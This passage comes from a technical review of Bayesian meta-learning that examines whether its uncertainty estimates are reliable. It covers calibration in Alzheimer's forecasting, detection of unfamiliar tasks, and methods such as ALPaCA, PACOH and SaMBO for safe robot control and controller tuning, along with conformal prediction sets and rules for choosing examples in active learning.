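3. The class whose score grows fastest leads by an ever larger margin, and the softmax formula turns a large margin into a probability close to 1.
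4. The same happens if only the date changes, because the scan then contributes a constant to the calculation.
5. The context set changes the regions and the rates, but for any given patient the network is still linear within each region.

For example, suppose two classes start with equal scores and one gains 0.5 on the other every year. The probability of the gaining class rises to 82% after three years and 99.98% after 17. The proof requires the scores to change at different rates over time, so it doesn't cover a network that ignores the date, which would never become certain. A trained network is unlikely to have exactly equal rates.

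The Bayesian version treats the last-layer weights as uncertain, using the Laplace approximation as LLAMA does, but only for that layer. The Gaussian is centred on the averaged weights, and its width depends on the patient's own records and a prior variance. The model samples class scores from the resulting distribution and averages the probabilities, which adds one or two seconds per person. The approximation assumes that the averaged weights are the most probable ones for this patient, but training doesn't guarantee this.

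The features grow with the date, so the uncertainty about the scores grows too. If the margin in the example has a standard deviation that also grows by 0.5 a year, the leading class has a probability of about 75% after three years and 84% after 17, where it levels off. If the standard deviation grows by only 0.1 a year, the probability after 17 years is still about 99.9%. How well the remedy works therefore depends on the width of the posterior, which is largely determined by the prior variance when there are only a few scans per person. Hoffmann and Klein describe their model as guaranteed to be less overconfident, but their theorems cover only the version without the Bayesian step, and their evidence for the remedy is experimental.

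### The Alzheimer's results

The first experiment used 1,000 simulated patients with a disease that causes visible lesions and has ten levels of severity. The context points came from a window of about 14 months, and the test dates extended more than four years on either side. Inside the window, both versions were about 78% accurate. Outside it, accuracy fell to about 14%, and the Bayesian step lowered the ECE from 0.64 to 0.39.

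If the Bayesian model's calibration errors were all towards overconfidence, an ECE of 0.39 with 14% accuracy means that it was still about 53% confident on average. Its Brier score of 1.15 was better than the ordinary model's 1.44, but worse than the 0.90 it would have scored by giving each of the ten levels a probability of 10%.

The second experiment used data from real patients in the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative (ADNI). The models trained on 942 observations of 242 people from 2005 to 2008. Hoffmann and Klein tested them on other people from the same years and on later scans from the study's ADNI3 (2016–2022) and ADNI4 (2023–2025) phases. They also compared the models with a single network that ignores the patient's history.

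| Model | ECE, 2005–2008 | ECE, ADNI3 | ECE, ADNI4 | NLL, ADNI3 | NLL, ADNI4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.10 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 1.51 | 1.67 |
| Single network, Bayesian last layer | 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 1.18 | 1.12 |
| Meta-learner | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Meta-learner, Bayesian last layer | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.74 | 0.79 |

Most of the improvement came from using the patient's history. The Bayesian step then lowered the meta-learner's ECE from 0.22 to 0.18 on ADNI3 and from 0.28 to 0.18 on ADNI4, but it left the negative log-likelihood (NLL) unchanged to two decimals. A real improvement in the probabilities should normally lower the NLL too.

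The test sets are also very small. ADNI3 supplied 92 observations of 42 people, and ADNI4 supplied 11 observations of 11 people. With 11 predictions, even a perfectly calibrated model would typically have an ECE above 0.1 by chance. Hoffmann and Klein also chose the prior variance using in-sample data and a small fraction of the out-of-sample data. A clinic making its first long-range forecasts would not have any out-of-sample data.

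The accuracy scores raise another doubt. The macro-F1 score measures how well a model identifies each of the three categories and averages the results. Both versions of the meta-learner scored 27.10% on ADNI3 and 25.93% on ADNI4. A model that assigned every scan to the same category would get exactly these scores if that category were correct for 63 of the 92 ADNI3 scans and 7 of the 11 ADNI4 scans. Hoffmann and Klein left the rule of always predicting the most common category out of this comparison because they considered it uninformative. If the meta-learner was in effect following that rule, its calibration results describe only its confidence in giving every scan the same answer.

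### A limit on the cost of unfamiliar inputs

*In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* gives a theorem about unfamiliar inputs for networks that read the context set directly. The theorem splits the squared error into the posterior variance and the Bayes gap. The posterior variance is the error that even the ideal Bayesian predictor would make, and only more context can reduce it. The Bayes gap is the average squared distance between the network's prediction and the ideal predictor's.

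The theorem covers inputs from a new distribution when the tasks and noise stay the same. The Bayes gap then changes by at most a constant times the Wasserstein distance between the old and new data, which is the smallest average distance the old examples would have to move to become the new ones. The constant is larger if small changes in the input can greatly change the output of the network or the ideal predictor. Limiting the network's sensitivity may therefore make it more robust.

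The result is an upper bound, so the penalty can grow with the shift but doesn't have to. It covers only the error of the average prediction, so a network could satisfy the bound and still greatly underestimate its uncertainty. The theorem also assumes that the distribution of tasks stays fixed, so it does not apply to the narrow-prior example, where the slope was unusual.

### Choosing a prior by causal similarity

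One response to an unusual task is to give it a different prior. Mäkinen, Loría and Kaski (2026), in *Bayesian Meta-Learning with Expert Feedback for Task-Shift Adaptation through Causal Embeddings*, describe each task by a short list of numbers z, an embedding that summarises its causal mechanism. The prior for the task's weights is then

φ ~ N(θ + Wz, σ²I)

where W is a matrix learned across tasks. Tasks with similar mechanisms get similar priors. For a new task, z is unknown, so the method asks an expert questions such as whether the new disease is more like asthma or more like heart failure. It picks the questions whose answers should be most informative and estimates z from the answers.

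In the straight-line example, suppose the answers correctly indicate that the new task resembles earlier ones with slopes around 1.8. The prior becomes N(1.8, 0.25), and the prediction at x = 3 becomes 5.5 instead of 1.2. But its standard deviation is still 1.67, because the embedding moves only the centre of the prior. If the answers wrongly indicated slopes around −1.8, the prediction would be −3.1, with the same standard deviation. The method uses a single best estimate of z, and Mäkinen and colleagues leave it to future work to account for uncertainty about z in the predictions.

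The causal prior provably does no worse than one shared prior if the error in locating the new task is small enough compared with the task's distance from the average training task. The proof assumes that W gives exactly the best weights for the new task when applied to its true embedding, which is a strong assumption for an unfamiliar disease.

In simulations where the method received the true embeddings, it stayed accurate as new tasks moved further from the training tasks, while a shared prior got worse. In a second simulation, which used a simulated expert, its results were close to those with the true embeddings. A Gaussian process with a learned kernel also did well at every distance, without an expert.

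The real data came from UK Biobank, a large health study. The models trained on some heart and lung diseases and then predicted others. The score was the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the disease gets a higher risk estimate than one without it. For chronic obstructive lung disease, a version of the method with expert answers scored 0.820, compared with 0.791 for a model trained on that disease alone. For asthma, the scores were 0.620 and 0.587. For heart attacks, all three versions with expert answers scored between 0.677 and 0.693, below the 0.704 for the model trained on heart attacks alone.

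The gains are modest. The expert was a computer program whose answers came from the same causal analysis that produced the embeddings, applied to a larger dataset that included the new diseases. The score measures only whether patients are ranked correctly by risk, so the results don't show whether the probabilities were calibrated.

### Can a model recognise an unfamiliar task?

A model could also warn the user when a task looks unfamiliar, for example by testing how probable the context labels are under the learned prior. With the prior N(0, 0.25), the prediction for y at x = 1 has mean 0 and standard deviation 1.12. The observed value of 2 is 1.8 standard deviations away, and about 7% of familiar tasks would produce a value at least that extreme, so this one point is weak evidence that the task is unfamiliar. If four observations at x = 1 averaged 2, only about 0.5% of familiar tasks would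 produce an average at least that extreme, and a single observation of 6 at x = 3 would be rarer still.

Park, Almecija and colleagues (2022), in *Tractable Uncertainty-Aware Meta-Learning*, turn this idea into a method for neural networks, LUMA, which they published in its final form in 2026. LUMA treats the network as linear in its weights near a learned starting point, so the exact formulas for Gaussians apply. For K context labels y, the warning score is

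½ [ (y − m)ᵀ S⁻¹ (y − m) + ln det S + K ln 2π ]

where m and S are the mean and covariance that the prior predicts for those labels. This is their joint negative log-likelihood, and a high value indicates an unfamiliar task. If the training tasks come from several families, LUMA learns a separate Gaussian for each family.

Park and colleagues tested the warning on simple curves. In one test, the models trained on sine waves, and the unfamiliar tasks were straight lines and quadratic curves. In a harder test, the models trained on both sine waves and lines, so only the quadratic curves were unfamiliar. The table gives the probability, with five context points, that an unfamiliar task receives a higher warning score than a familiar one. A probability of 0.5 is no better than chance.

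| Method | Trained on sine waves | Trained on sine waves and lines |
|---|---|---|
| PLATIPUS | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| Bayesian MAML | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Conditional neural process | 1.00 | 0.51 |
| Transformer neural process | 1.00 | 0.52 |
| Deep kernel transfer | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| LUMA | 1.00 | 0.99 |

The neural processes recognised unfamiliar tasks almost perfectly after training on one family of tasks, but not at all after training on two. Park and colleagues attribute the failure to the encoder, which compresses every context set into a single summary, making a new family hard to distinguish from a familiar one. Bayesian MAML scored 0.58 in the harder test, little better than chance, even with ten context points. Deep kernel transfer gave higher warning scores to familiar tasks than to unfamiliar ones.

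LUMA's results are the best evidence that a meta-learner can recognise an unfamiliar task, but they come from functions of one input. Park and colleagues also tested LUMA's predictions on images of objects, but not whether it could recognise unfamiliar tasks there. LUMA doesn't yet handle classification.

For networks trained on simulations, Schmitt and colleagues propose a different warning. They train the network that summarises each dataset so that the summaries of simulated datasets follow a Gaussian distribution. Real data trigger the warning if their summaries lie far from that distribution. Schmitt and colleagues report that this worked reliably on toy examples and on problems from cell biology, decision making and disease outbreaks, so it has been tested more widely than the other method. It can't detect differences that the summaries leave out, and neither method can detect an unfamiliar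 task whose context set looks like that of a familiar one.

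## Can the uncertainty estimates support safety-critical prediction and control?

A warning that a task looks unfamiliar improves safety only if it changes a decision. For example, a hospital might send the case to a specialist, or a robot might switch to a slower controller. Uncertainty on familiar tasks should also change decisions, and how it does so determines which errors in the estimate are dangerous.

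### Asking a person, leaving a margin, or guarding against a whole set

The simplest rule is to abstain when confidence is low. Suppose a wrong diagnosis costs 20 times as much as asking a specialist. The classifier should then answer only when its probability of being right is above 95%. If it is right on 97% of the cases it answers with 97% confidence, its errors cost an average of 0.6 consultations per case. If it is right on only 85% of them, the average is three consultations, and asking the specialist every time would have been cheaper. Miscalibration far below the threshold does no harm, because the specialist sees those cases anyway. Expected calibration error (ECE), which averages over all confidence levels, can therefore be low for an unsafe classifier and high for a safe one.

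Another rule is to leave a margin. Suppose a dose x of a drug causes a side effect of severity φx, which has to stay below 10, and the slope φ differs between patients. As in the straight-line example, the prior is N(0, 4) and a dose of 1 gives a reading of 2. The 95% interval for the slope is then −0.2 to 3.4. A doctor who plans for the upper end allows a dose of 3.0, whereas planning for the average slope of 1.6 would allow 6.3. With the mistaken prior N(0, 0.25), the upper end is only 1.3 and the allowed dose is 7.8. If the patient's true slope is 2, that dose causes a side effect of severity 15.7. The margin works as long as the dangerous tail of the distribution is wide enough. If the tail is too wide, the dose is smaller than it needs to be and the patient loses some of the drug's benefit.

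A controller makes hundreds of such decisions in a row. If every step had an independent 5% chance of a collision, a robot would almost certainly collide within 100 steps. In practice the errors share a cause, such as a payload heavier than the model expects, which makes the model wrong at every step. Instead of limiting the risk at each step, a designer can find a set of values of φ that contains the true value with 95% probability, and allow only actions that are safe for every value in the set. The risk is then at most 5% for the whole journey, however long it takes. This rule puts the strictest requirement on the estimate, because the set has to contain the true value at every step while the robot keeps updating it.

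### ALPaCA: exact updates for the last layer

Most of the control methods discussed here need an update that is fast and simple enough to analyse mathematically. Harrison, Sharma and Pavone (2018), in *Meta-Learning Priors for Efficient Online Bayesian Regression*, introduced one called ALPaCA. A neural network turns each input into a list of features ψ(x), and the output is a weighted sum of the features plus Gaussian noise of variance σ². The weights φ of this last layer are the task parameters, with the prior N(φ̄₀, σ²Λ₀⁻¹). After t observations, the posterior has an exact formula:

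Λₜ = Λ₀ + Σ ψ(xₛ) ψ(xₛ)ᵀ

φ̄ₜ = Λₜ⁻¹ (Λ₀ φ̄₀ + Σ ψ(xₛ) yₛ)

The prediction at a new input x has mean φ̄ₜᵀψ(x) and variance σ²(1 + ψ(x)ᵀ Λₜ⁻¹ ψ(x)). The 1 accounts for noise, and the other term accounts for uncertainty about φ. With a single feature, ψ(x) = x, these formulas give the same results as the straight-line example.

The robot can also update the inverse of Λ directly, one observation at a time:

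Λₜ⁻¹ = Λₜ₋₁⁻¹ − (Λₜ₋₁⁻¹ψₜ)(Λₜ₋₁⁻¹ψₜ)ᵀ / (1 + ψₜᵀ Λₜ₋₁⁻¹ ψₜ)

For d features, this takes on the order of d² operations instead of d³, and the time per update doesn't grow with the amount of data.

Meta-training happens offline. For each of several training tasks, the algorithm picks a random number of points as the context, applies the update, and scores its predictions for the remaining points by negative log-likelihood. Gradient descent through the exact formula then adjusts the network, φ̄₀ and Λ₀ together. Because the context size varies, the prior has to give sensible uncertainty estimates after any number of observations.

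Harrison and colleagues tested ALPaCA on a simulated pendulum whose mass and length varied between tasks, and on a simulated hopping robot with varying friction and torso size. Its predictions improved within a few observations, while MAML's improved little. MAML gives only point predictions, so this comparison used squared error.

Human drivers were harder to predict. ALPaCA improved more slowly in a third test, where 19 pairs of people had to swap lanes without talking or colliding. Harrison and colleagues suggest that the data often have two peaks, one for going straight and one for changing lane. ALPaCA's forecast has only one peak, so it can predict that the other car will be between the lanes. They acknowledge that PLATIPUS and Bayesian MAML can represent a wider range of distributions, but argue that speed and efficient use of data matter more for many robots.

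As with the straight lines, the variance doesn't depend on the observed y, so wildly improbable observations leave ALPaCA no less confident.

### A guard against too few training tasks

ALPaCA has no protection against meta-overfitting, which Harrison and colleagues list among its limitations. *PACOH* addresses this problem for Gaussian processes and Bayesian neural networks. Its Gaussian process version is closely related to ALPaCA. *ALPaCA vs. GP-based Prior Learning* (2020) shows that ALPaCA makes exactly the same predictions as a Gaussian process with a particular kernel built from the learned features. The two training objectives also match if the context sizes are uniformly distributed, because the log probability of a dataset is the sum of the log probabilities of each point given the earlier ones.

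*PACOH* adds a hyper-prior, a distribution over priors that favours simple ones. It derives the best way to combine the hyper-prior with the data from a PAC-Bayesian bound ("probably approximately correct"), which limits the average loss on new tasks with high probability. For n tasks with m points each and the settings used for Gaussian processes, the result is

Q(θ) ∝ P(θ) · ∏ᵢ p(Dᵢ | θ)^(1/(m+1))

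where P is the hyper-prior. Ordinary Bayesian inference would have an exponent of 1. With this exponent, a task with 100 points counts about as much as a single point would, so ten tasks cannot overwhelm the hyper-prior however many points each of them has. More tasks gradually do. The algorithm keeps several priors drawn from Q, using the Stein update from Bayesian MAML, and so represents some of the uncertainty about θ that empirical Bayes leaves out.

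The theorem bounds the average loss on tasks from the same distribution as the training tasks, but not how often an interval fails to contain the true value. The experiments measured calibration separately, and the table gives the regression calibration error for four datasets.

| Method | X-ray laser settings | Coma score, intensive care | Haematocrit, intensive care | Temperature sensors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
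| Gaussian process, no meta-learning | 0.135 | 0.268 | 0.277 | 0.119 |
| Bayesian MAML | 0.115 | 0.279 | 0.423 | 0.161 |
| Neural process | 0.131 | 0.299 | 0.319 | 0.210 |
| PACOH, Gaussian process | 0.038 | 0.262 | 0.296 | 0.098 |
| PACOH, neural network | 0.027 | 0.267 | 0.302 | 0.067 |

PACOH's advantage is large for the laser and the sensors, where the tasks closely resemble each other. In the intensive-care data, where each patient is a task, every method had a calibration error above 0.25, the score of an unbiased forecast with no spread, so a doctor could not base a safety margin on these intervals. For haematocrit, the share of red cells in the blood, the best-calibrated method learned nothing from other patients.

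The hyper-prior acts on the parameters of the learned prior, so it only indirectly controls that prior's predictions at inputs that no training task covered. F-PACOH, a 2021 successor, acts on the predictions themselves. It penalises differences between the learned prior's predictions and those of a plain Gaussian process at randomly chosen inputs. The data outweigh this penalty where the training tasks have data, but elsewhere the learned prior returns to the plain Gaussian process and its wide intervals. Their width depends on that Gaussian process's kernel, which has to be chosen by hand.

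### Learning a robot's dynamics safely

Lew, Sharma and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Active Dynamics Learning and Control*, combine ALPaCA with the rule of guarding against a whole set. Their example is a robot that assists astronauts and has to move payloads it has never handled. The robot's next state is the sum of a known function of its current state and action, an unknown function that depends on the payload, and a bounded disturbance. ALPaCA learns the unknown function. Lew and colleagues require a probability of at least 1 − δ that all constraints hold at all times. Many earlier methods limited only the risk of violating each constraint at each step separately.

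They make three main assumptions:

1. The robot starts in a region where a simple existing controller can keep it indefinitely, whatever the payload.
2. For every possible payload, some last-layer weights φ\* reproduce the true dynamics exactly.
3. The prior is wide enough. A region that should contain φ\* for a given share of payloads, according to the prior, contains it for at least that share.

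Their first theorem then gives a set that contains φ\* at all times with high probability. The set consists of every φ whose distance from the current mean φ̄ₜ, measured in units set by Λₜ, is at most

β = σ [ √(2 ln( √(det Λₜ / det Λ₀) / δᵢ )) + √( χ²(1 − δᵢ) · λ_max(Λ₀) / λ_min(Λₜ) ) ]

Here δᵢ is δ divided by twice the number of state variables, χ²(1 − δᵢ) is a quantile of the chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom per weight, and λ_max and λ_min are the largest and smallest eigenvalues. The first term accounts for noise and grows slowly as data accumulate, because the robot rechecks the set after every observation and so has more chances to be misled. The second term accounts for errors in the prior mean and shrinks once there are data in every direction.

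The table shows the downside of this protection in the drug example. It compares the dose allowed by the ordinary 95% interval with the dose allowed by the set, with δ = 0.05.

| Prior for the slope | Readings at dose 1 | True slope | Largest safe dose | Allowed by the interval | Allowed by the set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N(0, 4) | One, of 2 | 2 | 5 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| N(0, 4) | Ten, averaging 2 | 2 | 5 | 3.9 | 3.2 |
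| N(0, 0.25) | One, of 2 | 2 | 5 | 7.8 | 4.0 |
| N(0, 0.25) | One, of 4 | 4 | 2.5 | 6.0 | 3.4 |

In the first row, the set is about twice as wide as the interval. In the third row, its extra width happens to be enough to make up for the mistaken prior. In the last row, the patient is further from the prior, the third assumption fails badly, and both rules allow a harmful dose.

To plan a movement, the algorithm computes where the robot could be after each step for every φ in the set and every possible disturbance. It accepts the plan only if all of these positions avoid the obstacles. With a heavy or awkward payload, there may be no such plan that reaches the goal. The robot then makes small, safe movements that reveal more about the payload, and heads for the goal once the set has shrunk enough. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025) uses a similar scheme. Each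 plan must end in a known safe region under every dynamics model that is still plausible, and exploration continues until the models' predictions nearly match everywhere the robot can safely go.

Lew and colleagues tested their method in simulation on two nonlinear systems, where it learned the dynamics safely and brought each system to its goal. They also ran it in real time on hardware. The paper illustrates the method with a free-flyer, a platform that imitates a spacecraft moving in a plane.

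The third assumption is weaker than full calibration, because the prior only has to be cautious enough at one level. Lew and colleagues point out that engineers can check the second and third assumptions on validation data before deployment. However, the check needs a lot of data. For a robot with six state variables and δ = 0.05, the prior region has to contain the true weights for 99.6% of payloads. To confirm that with 95% confidence, an engineer would need to test about 720 new payloads without a failure. A simulator can supply them, but the check would then miss errors in the simulator.

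Lew and colleagues also train the model to keep β small, which gives tighter sets and lets the robot do more. They note that this preserves safety only as long as the assumptions hold.

### Barrier functions with a learned correction

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Model-Assisted Probabilistic Safe Adaptive Control With Meta-Bayesian Learning*, use the same kind of Bayesian last layer with a different safety rule. A control barrier function h(x) measures how far the system is from danger and is at least zero in the safe region. The controller may let h fall, but only at a rate limited by its current value:

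dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

where α is an increasing function that is zero at h = 0. The system can approach the edge of the safe region but has to slow down as it gets closer. At each moment the controller picks the permitted action closest to the one it would otherwise have taken.

Suppose h is the distance to an obstacle in metres and α(h) = 0.5h per second. At 4 metres, the robot may approach at up to 2 metres per second. An unknown wind also changes the distance, and the model estimates its effect as −0.3 metres per second with a standard deviation of 0.2. A controller that plans for two standard deviations assumes −0.7 and approaches at no more than 1.3 metres per second. At 1 metre, the same rule makes the robot move away at 0.2 metres per second, although it could safely stay where it is. Overestimating the uncertainty therefore keeps the robot out of safe places.

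Wang and colleagues' model estimates only one number, the unknown part of dh/dt, whereas Lew and colleagues' model estimates a correction for each state variable. Wang and colleagues argue that estimating one number is much simpler. Their method also allows the safe region to change between tasks.

In an illustration with 10 or 20 samples from one safe trajectory, a Gaussian process without meta-learning labelled much of the safe area as unsafe, while the meta-learned model came much closer to the true boundary. In obstacle-avoidance tests, Wang and colleagues report that their method outperformed a controller that plans for the worst case and one based on a Gaussian process, with and without new samples during the task.

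The theory gives conditions under which the system stays safe with a chosen probability. It assumes that the controller can measure the state and the rate of change of h, that the noise has thin tails, and that some weighted combination of the learned features matches the unknown term apart from this noise. Wang and colleagues set a required probability that the state x lies in the safe region. Lew and colleagues set a stronger requirement, a single probability that covers the whole trajectory.

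### Tuning a controller on a real machine

Rothfuss, Koenig and colleagues (2022), in *Meta-Learning Priors for Safe Bayesian Optimization*, deal with a machine whose settings an engineer wants to improve by trial and error. Every trial has to satisfy a safety constraint q(x) ≤ 0, but the engineer learns the value of q at a setting only by trying it. Safe Bayesian optimisation models q with a Gaussian process and tries only settings for which

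μ(x) + β σ(x) < 0

where μ and σ are the predicted mean and standard deviation of q. As trials accumulate, the intervals shrink and the set of permitted settings grows. SafeOpt, a well-known algorithm of this kind, expands the set in all directions, and GoOSE expands it only towards promising settings.

The intervals depend on the kernel's variance and its lengthscale, which is roughly the distance over which the function changes noticeably. If the lengthscale is too long, the model assumes that q is smoother than it is, and the engineer tries unsafe settings. If it is too short, exploration barely progresses. Rothfuss and colleagues choose both properties from data on earlier tasks. They look for the narrowest intervals that still contain the recorded values at least as often as they should. Their search relies on the fact that kernel changes that narrow the intervals also reduce their coverage.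 F-PACOH reverts to the chosen kernel where data are missing. The full method, SaMBO, runs SafeOpt or GoOSE with the meta-learned prior.

The real machine was a high-precision linear axis for inspecting silicon wafers. The goal was to set three controller gains to minimise the position error while keeping vibration below a limit. Each movement size, from 10 micrometres to 10 millimetres, counted as a separate task, and the prior came from 20 tasks with 400 measurements each. The experiments also included two artificial problems and a simulation of the machine. The baselines were SafeOpt and GoOSE with the same carefully chosen kernel but no meta-learned prior.

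No method violated a constraint in any environment, and SaMBO reached good settings much faster than the baselines. In a separate test on the tuning problem, Rothfuss and colleagues ran GoOSE with a grid of kernels, and every kernel that passed the calibration check on earlier tasks led to a run without violations. This supports using calibration on past tasks to predict safety on new tasks of the same kind.

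Each method ran five times on each of at least four new tasks, which is a small number of runs for a claim about rare events. Twenty independent runs without a violation are compatible with a violation rate of up to 14% per run, and runs on the same task are not independent. The earlier data came from cautious SafeOpt runs and contained only safe settings, so the calibration check included no values of q above the limit. Rothfuss and colleagues warn that the method may fail to ensure safety if there is too little data or if tasks differ systematically from the earlier ones.

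Even the underlying algorithms are less safe in practice than in theory. Lew and colleagues note that the value of β required by the Gaussian process theorems is often too large to be useful, so researchers use a lower one in experiments, where the proof no longer applies. Fiedler et al., in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, analyse this and other practical problems of SafeOpt and its descendants. One of their alternatives relies instead on a limit to how steeply the function can change.

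### What the proofs take for granted

The three applications differ in how much of their safety rests on a proof.

| Application | What the theory covers | What has to be true of the new task |
|---|---|---|
| Robot dynamics (Lew and colleagues) | All constraints hold at all times with probability 1 − δ | Some last-layer weights reproduce its dynamics, and the prior gives them enough room |
| Barrier functions (Wang and colleagues) | The state stays in the safe region with a chosen probability | The unknown term is a weighted sum of the learned features, plus noise |
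| Controller tuning (Rothfuss and colleagues) | The search for the kernel; the safety of the full method rests on experiments | It resembles the earlier tasks |

In each case, the new task has to lie within the learned model class and the learned prior. If a robot's wheel slips on ice that no training task included, the features may be unable to express the change, and the confidence set can shrink around the wrong dynamics as data arrive. Lew and colleagues' analysis can allow for approximation error by enlarging the sets, but only if the size of the error is known.

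A warning score like LUMA's could catch some of these cases, and the simple controller from Lew and colleagues' first assumption would give the robot a safe fallback. But the robot has to be in a region where that controller works when the warning comes, and the theorem's guarantee that it can return there holds only if the model is right.

### Coverage without a correct posterior

Because the posterior may be wrong, another approach uses data to correct its intervals. Conformal prediction does this for a single task by ranking the model's errors on K held-out examples. For 90% coverage, it sets the margin to the error with rank 0.9(K + 1), rounded up. With 99 examples, that is the 90th smallest error. With five, it would be the sixth smallest of five, which doesn't exist, so the prediction set has to include every possible answer. A useful set requires at least nine held-out examples, and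 a few-shot task often has fewer.

Fisch, Schuster and colleagues (2021), in *Few-shot Conformal Prediction with Auxiliary Tasks*, use other tasks to make up for the missing examples. They treat the new task and the earlier ones as exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, and learn from the earlier tasks how to set the margin. The method works with any underlying model. On language, image and drug-discovery problems, it kept the guarantee and gave much smaller prediction sets than conformal prediction on the new task alone.

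That guarantee is marginal, so it averages over tasks as well as examples. Like a low pooled calibration error, it can occur even when results on some tasks are poor. For example, 90% coverage could mean 99% for four fifths of patients and 54% for the rest.

*PAC Prediction Sets for Meta-Learning* (2022) presents a method that guarantees a limit on the error rate for most individual tasks. The user sets ε, α and δ, which were 0.1, 0.1 and 0.00001 in a test on heart-disease data. With these settings, the prediction sets miss the right answer at most 10% of the time on at least 90% of future tasks, with probability at least 1 − δ over the calibration data. The method met this target in tests, but a conformal method for meta-learning exceeded the error limit on too many tasks.

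The stronger guarantee needs more data, as the paper acknowledges. Even if the sets work on every calibration task, it takes 29 tasks to be 95% sure that they work on at least 90% of future tasks, and 110 to be 99.999% sure. The guarantee doesn't limit errors on the remaining 10%, which may well include the unusual patients.

*Bayesian meta learning for trustworthy uncertainty quantification* (Yuan and Doan, 2024) adds a coverage requirement to meta-training. Its method, Trust-Bayes, learns a mean and covariance function while requiring the intervals to contain the true value with probability at least 1 − δ. The requirement applies both before any data from the new task arrive and after the update. Coverage before the update matters for a robot, which has to act before it has learned anything about the task. The method doesn't assume that the true function belongs to any model class.

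Since the true coverage is unknown, Trust-Bayes uses a lower bound based on the training tasks. If each of the n tasks has unlimited evaluation points and c is the average coverage on them, the bound is

(1 − 2γ) (c − √( ln(2/γ) / 2n ))

for whichever γ between 0 and 0.5 makes it largest. Suppose the intervals contain every single training value, so that c = 1. With 100 tasks, the bound is still only 82%. It takes about 360 tasks to certify 90% coverage and about 1,600 to certify 95%. There is always a solution if n is large enough, because the method can widen the intervals without limit, so a certificate is no evidence that the intervals are narrow enough to use.

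The proof also has a gap because it treats the learned prior as fixed in advance, while Trust-Bayes chooses the prior using the same tasks used to certify it. This favours priors that cover those tasks by luck. Separate calibration tasks would avoid this. Yuan and Doan tested the method only in simulation, and their theory assumes noiseless observations.

Trust-Bayes's coverage is an average over functions and inputs, so its intervals could fail at the same dangerous input in every task if that input is rare. Lew and colleagues' guarantee covers every step of a trajectory, but it is still an average over payloads, because their third assumption allows the prior to miss a small share of them.

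All of these corrections still require familiar tasks. In the Alzheimer's study, calibration was worse on later scans, so a margin calibrated on the early scans would have been wrong for the later ones. The inputs must also stay familiar. Yuan and Doan assume that inputs are independent draws from a fixed distribution, but a robot or a safe optimiser chooses each input based on its earlier observations.

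## Do the uncertainty estimates help choose which examples to label?

Active learning means choosing which examples to label. A hospital may have thousands of unlabelled scans and a radiologist with time to read only five, and the model's uncertainty is supposed to show which five would improve it most. The selection rules below differ in which kind of uncertainty they use.

### Three rules for picking the next label

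- **Largest variance.** Draw several values of φ from the posterior, predict every candidate with each, and label the candidate where the predictions vary most. The idea is older than meta-learning. *A Survey of Active Learning for Natural Language Processing* (2022) traces it to a 1992 method called query-by-committee, in which several models vote on each candidate.
- **Largest predictive entropy.** Average the predictions first, then label the candidate whose averaged prediction has the highest entropy. For a Gaussian process, according to *Self-Correcting Bayesian Optimization through Bayesian Active Learning* (2023), this means the point with the highest variance.
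- **Largest mutual information.** Label the candidate whose outcome should reveal most about φ. This is the epistemic part of the entropy split. Neil Houlsby and colleagues turned it into a selection rule in 2011 under the name BALD, for Bayesian active learning by disagreement.

In the straight-line example, one point has been seen at x = 1 and the noise is the same everywhere, so all three rules rank a label at x = 3 above a second label at x = 1. For predicting at x = 3, the first choice is better because it cuts the epistemic variance there to 0.88, compared with 4.0 for the second.

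The rules diverge once the noise depends on the input. Suppose a new measurement would have a noise variance of 40 at x = 1, 1 at x = 2 and 20 at x = 3:

| Label at | Variance across models | Total variance | Mutual information (nats) | Epistemic variance at x = 3 afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = 1 | 0.8 | 40.8 | 0.01 | 7.1 |
| x = 2 | 3.2 | 4.2 | 0.72 | 1.7 |
| x = 3 | 7.2 | 27.2 | 0.15 | 5.3 |

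The entropy rule picks x = 1, where the total variance is highest, but a label there gives almost no information because nearly all of that variance is noise. The variance rule ignores noise and picks x = 3, where the models differ most. This is a better choice than x = 1, but the noise would make it hard to tell from the label which model is right. Mutual information picks x = 2, the best of the three.

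The variance rule can also miss disagreement between models if it compares only their mean predictions, because two models can predict the same mean but very different amounts of noise. *Self-Correcting Bayesian Optimization through Bayesian Active Learning* makes this objection to an older committee rule. *Bayesian Active Learning By Distribution Disagreement* (2025) extends BALD to regression models by comparing their whole predictive distributions.

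Choosing labels by mutual information can also waste them, because some information about φ doesn't affect the predictions the user needs. Suppose a task has one slope for negative inputs and a separate one for positive inputs, both with prior N(0, 4), and every target input is positive. With a noise variance of 1, a label at x = −5 provides 2.3 nats of information about φ and a label at x = 3 provides 1.8. The rule therefore picks x = −5, which doesn't improve the prediction for any target. *ALINE* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) discusses a remedy, the expected predictive information gain, which is the expected reduction in the entropy of the predictions, averaged over the target inputs.

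### The first two labelling experiments

Finn and colleagues tested the variance rule on their mixed family of lines and sine waves. Each task started with five labelled points from one small region of the input range, which left most of the curve undetermined. PLATIPUS then chose up to five more points, one at a time, each where its sampled curves varied most. MAML received random points, since it has no measure of ambiguity. After one to three extra labels, PLATIPUS had reduced its error much more than MAML.

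The test changed the model and the selection rule together, so it can't show how much the uncertainty estimate contributed. Natural controls would have been PLATIPUS with random points and MAML with the points that PLATIPUS chose. A rule with no posterior might also have done well, because the starting points were clustered and almost any distant point would have helped. For example, with a context point at x = 1 and inputs between −5 and 5, a rule that labels the input furthest from the existing ones picks x = −5, which is one of the two inputs with the highest epistemic variance in the straight-line family with constant noise.

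Kim and colleagues used the entropy rule on *mini*ImageNet. Bayesian MAML, with five copies, first adapted to one labelled image from each of five classes. It then went through a pool of 20 unlabelled images:

1. Pick the image with the highest predictive entropy.
2. Obtain its label and add it to the context set.
3. Take more Stein steps on the enlarged context set, starting from the current copies.
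4. Repeat until the pool is empty.

Bayesian MAML was consistently more accurate than an ensemble of MAML models, and its lead grew with more labels. Accuracy fell at first. Kim and colleagues attribute this to class imbalance, because the rule for choosing images ignores how many from each class already have labels.

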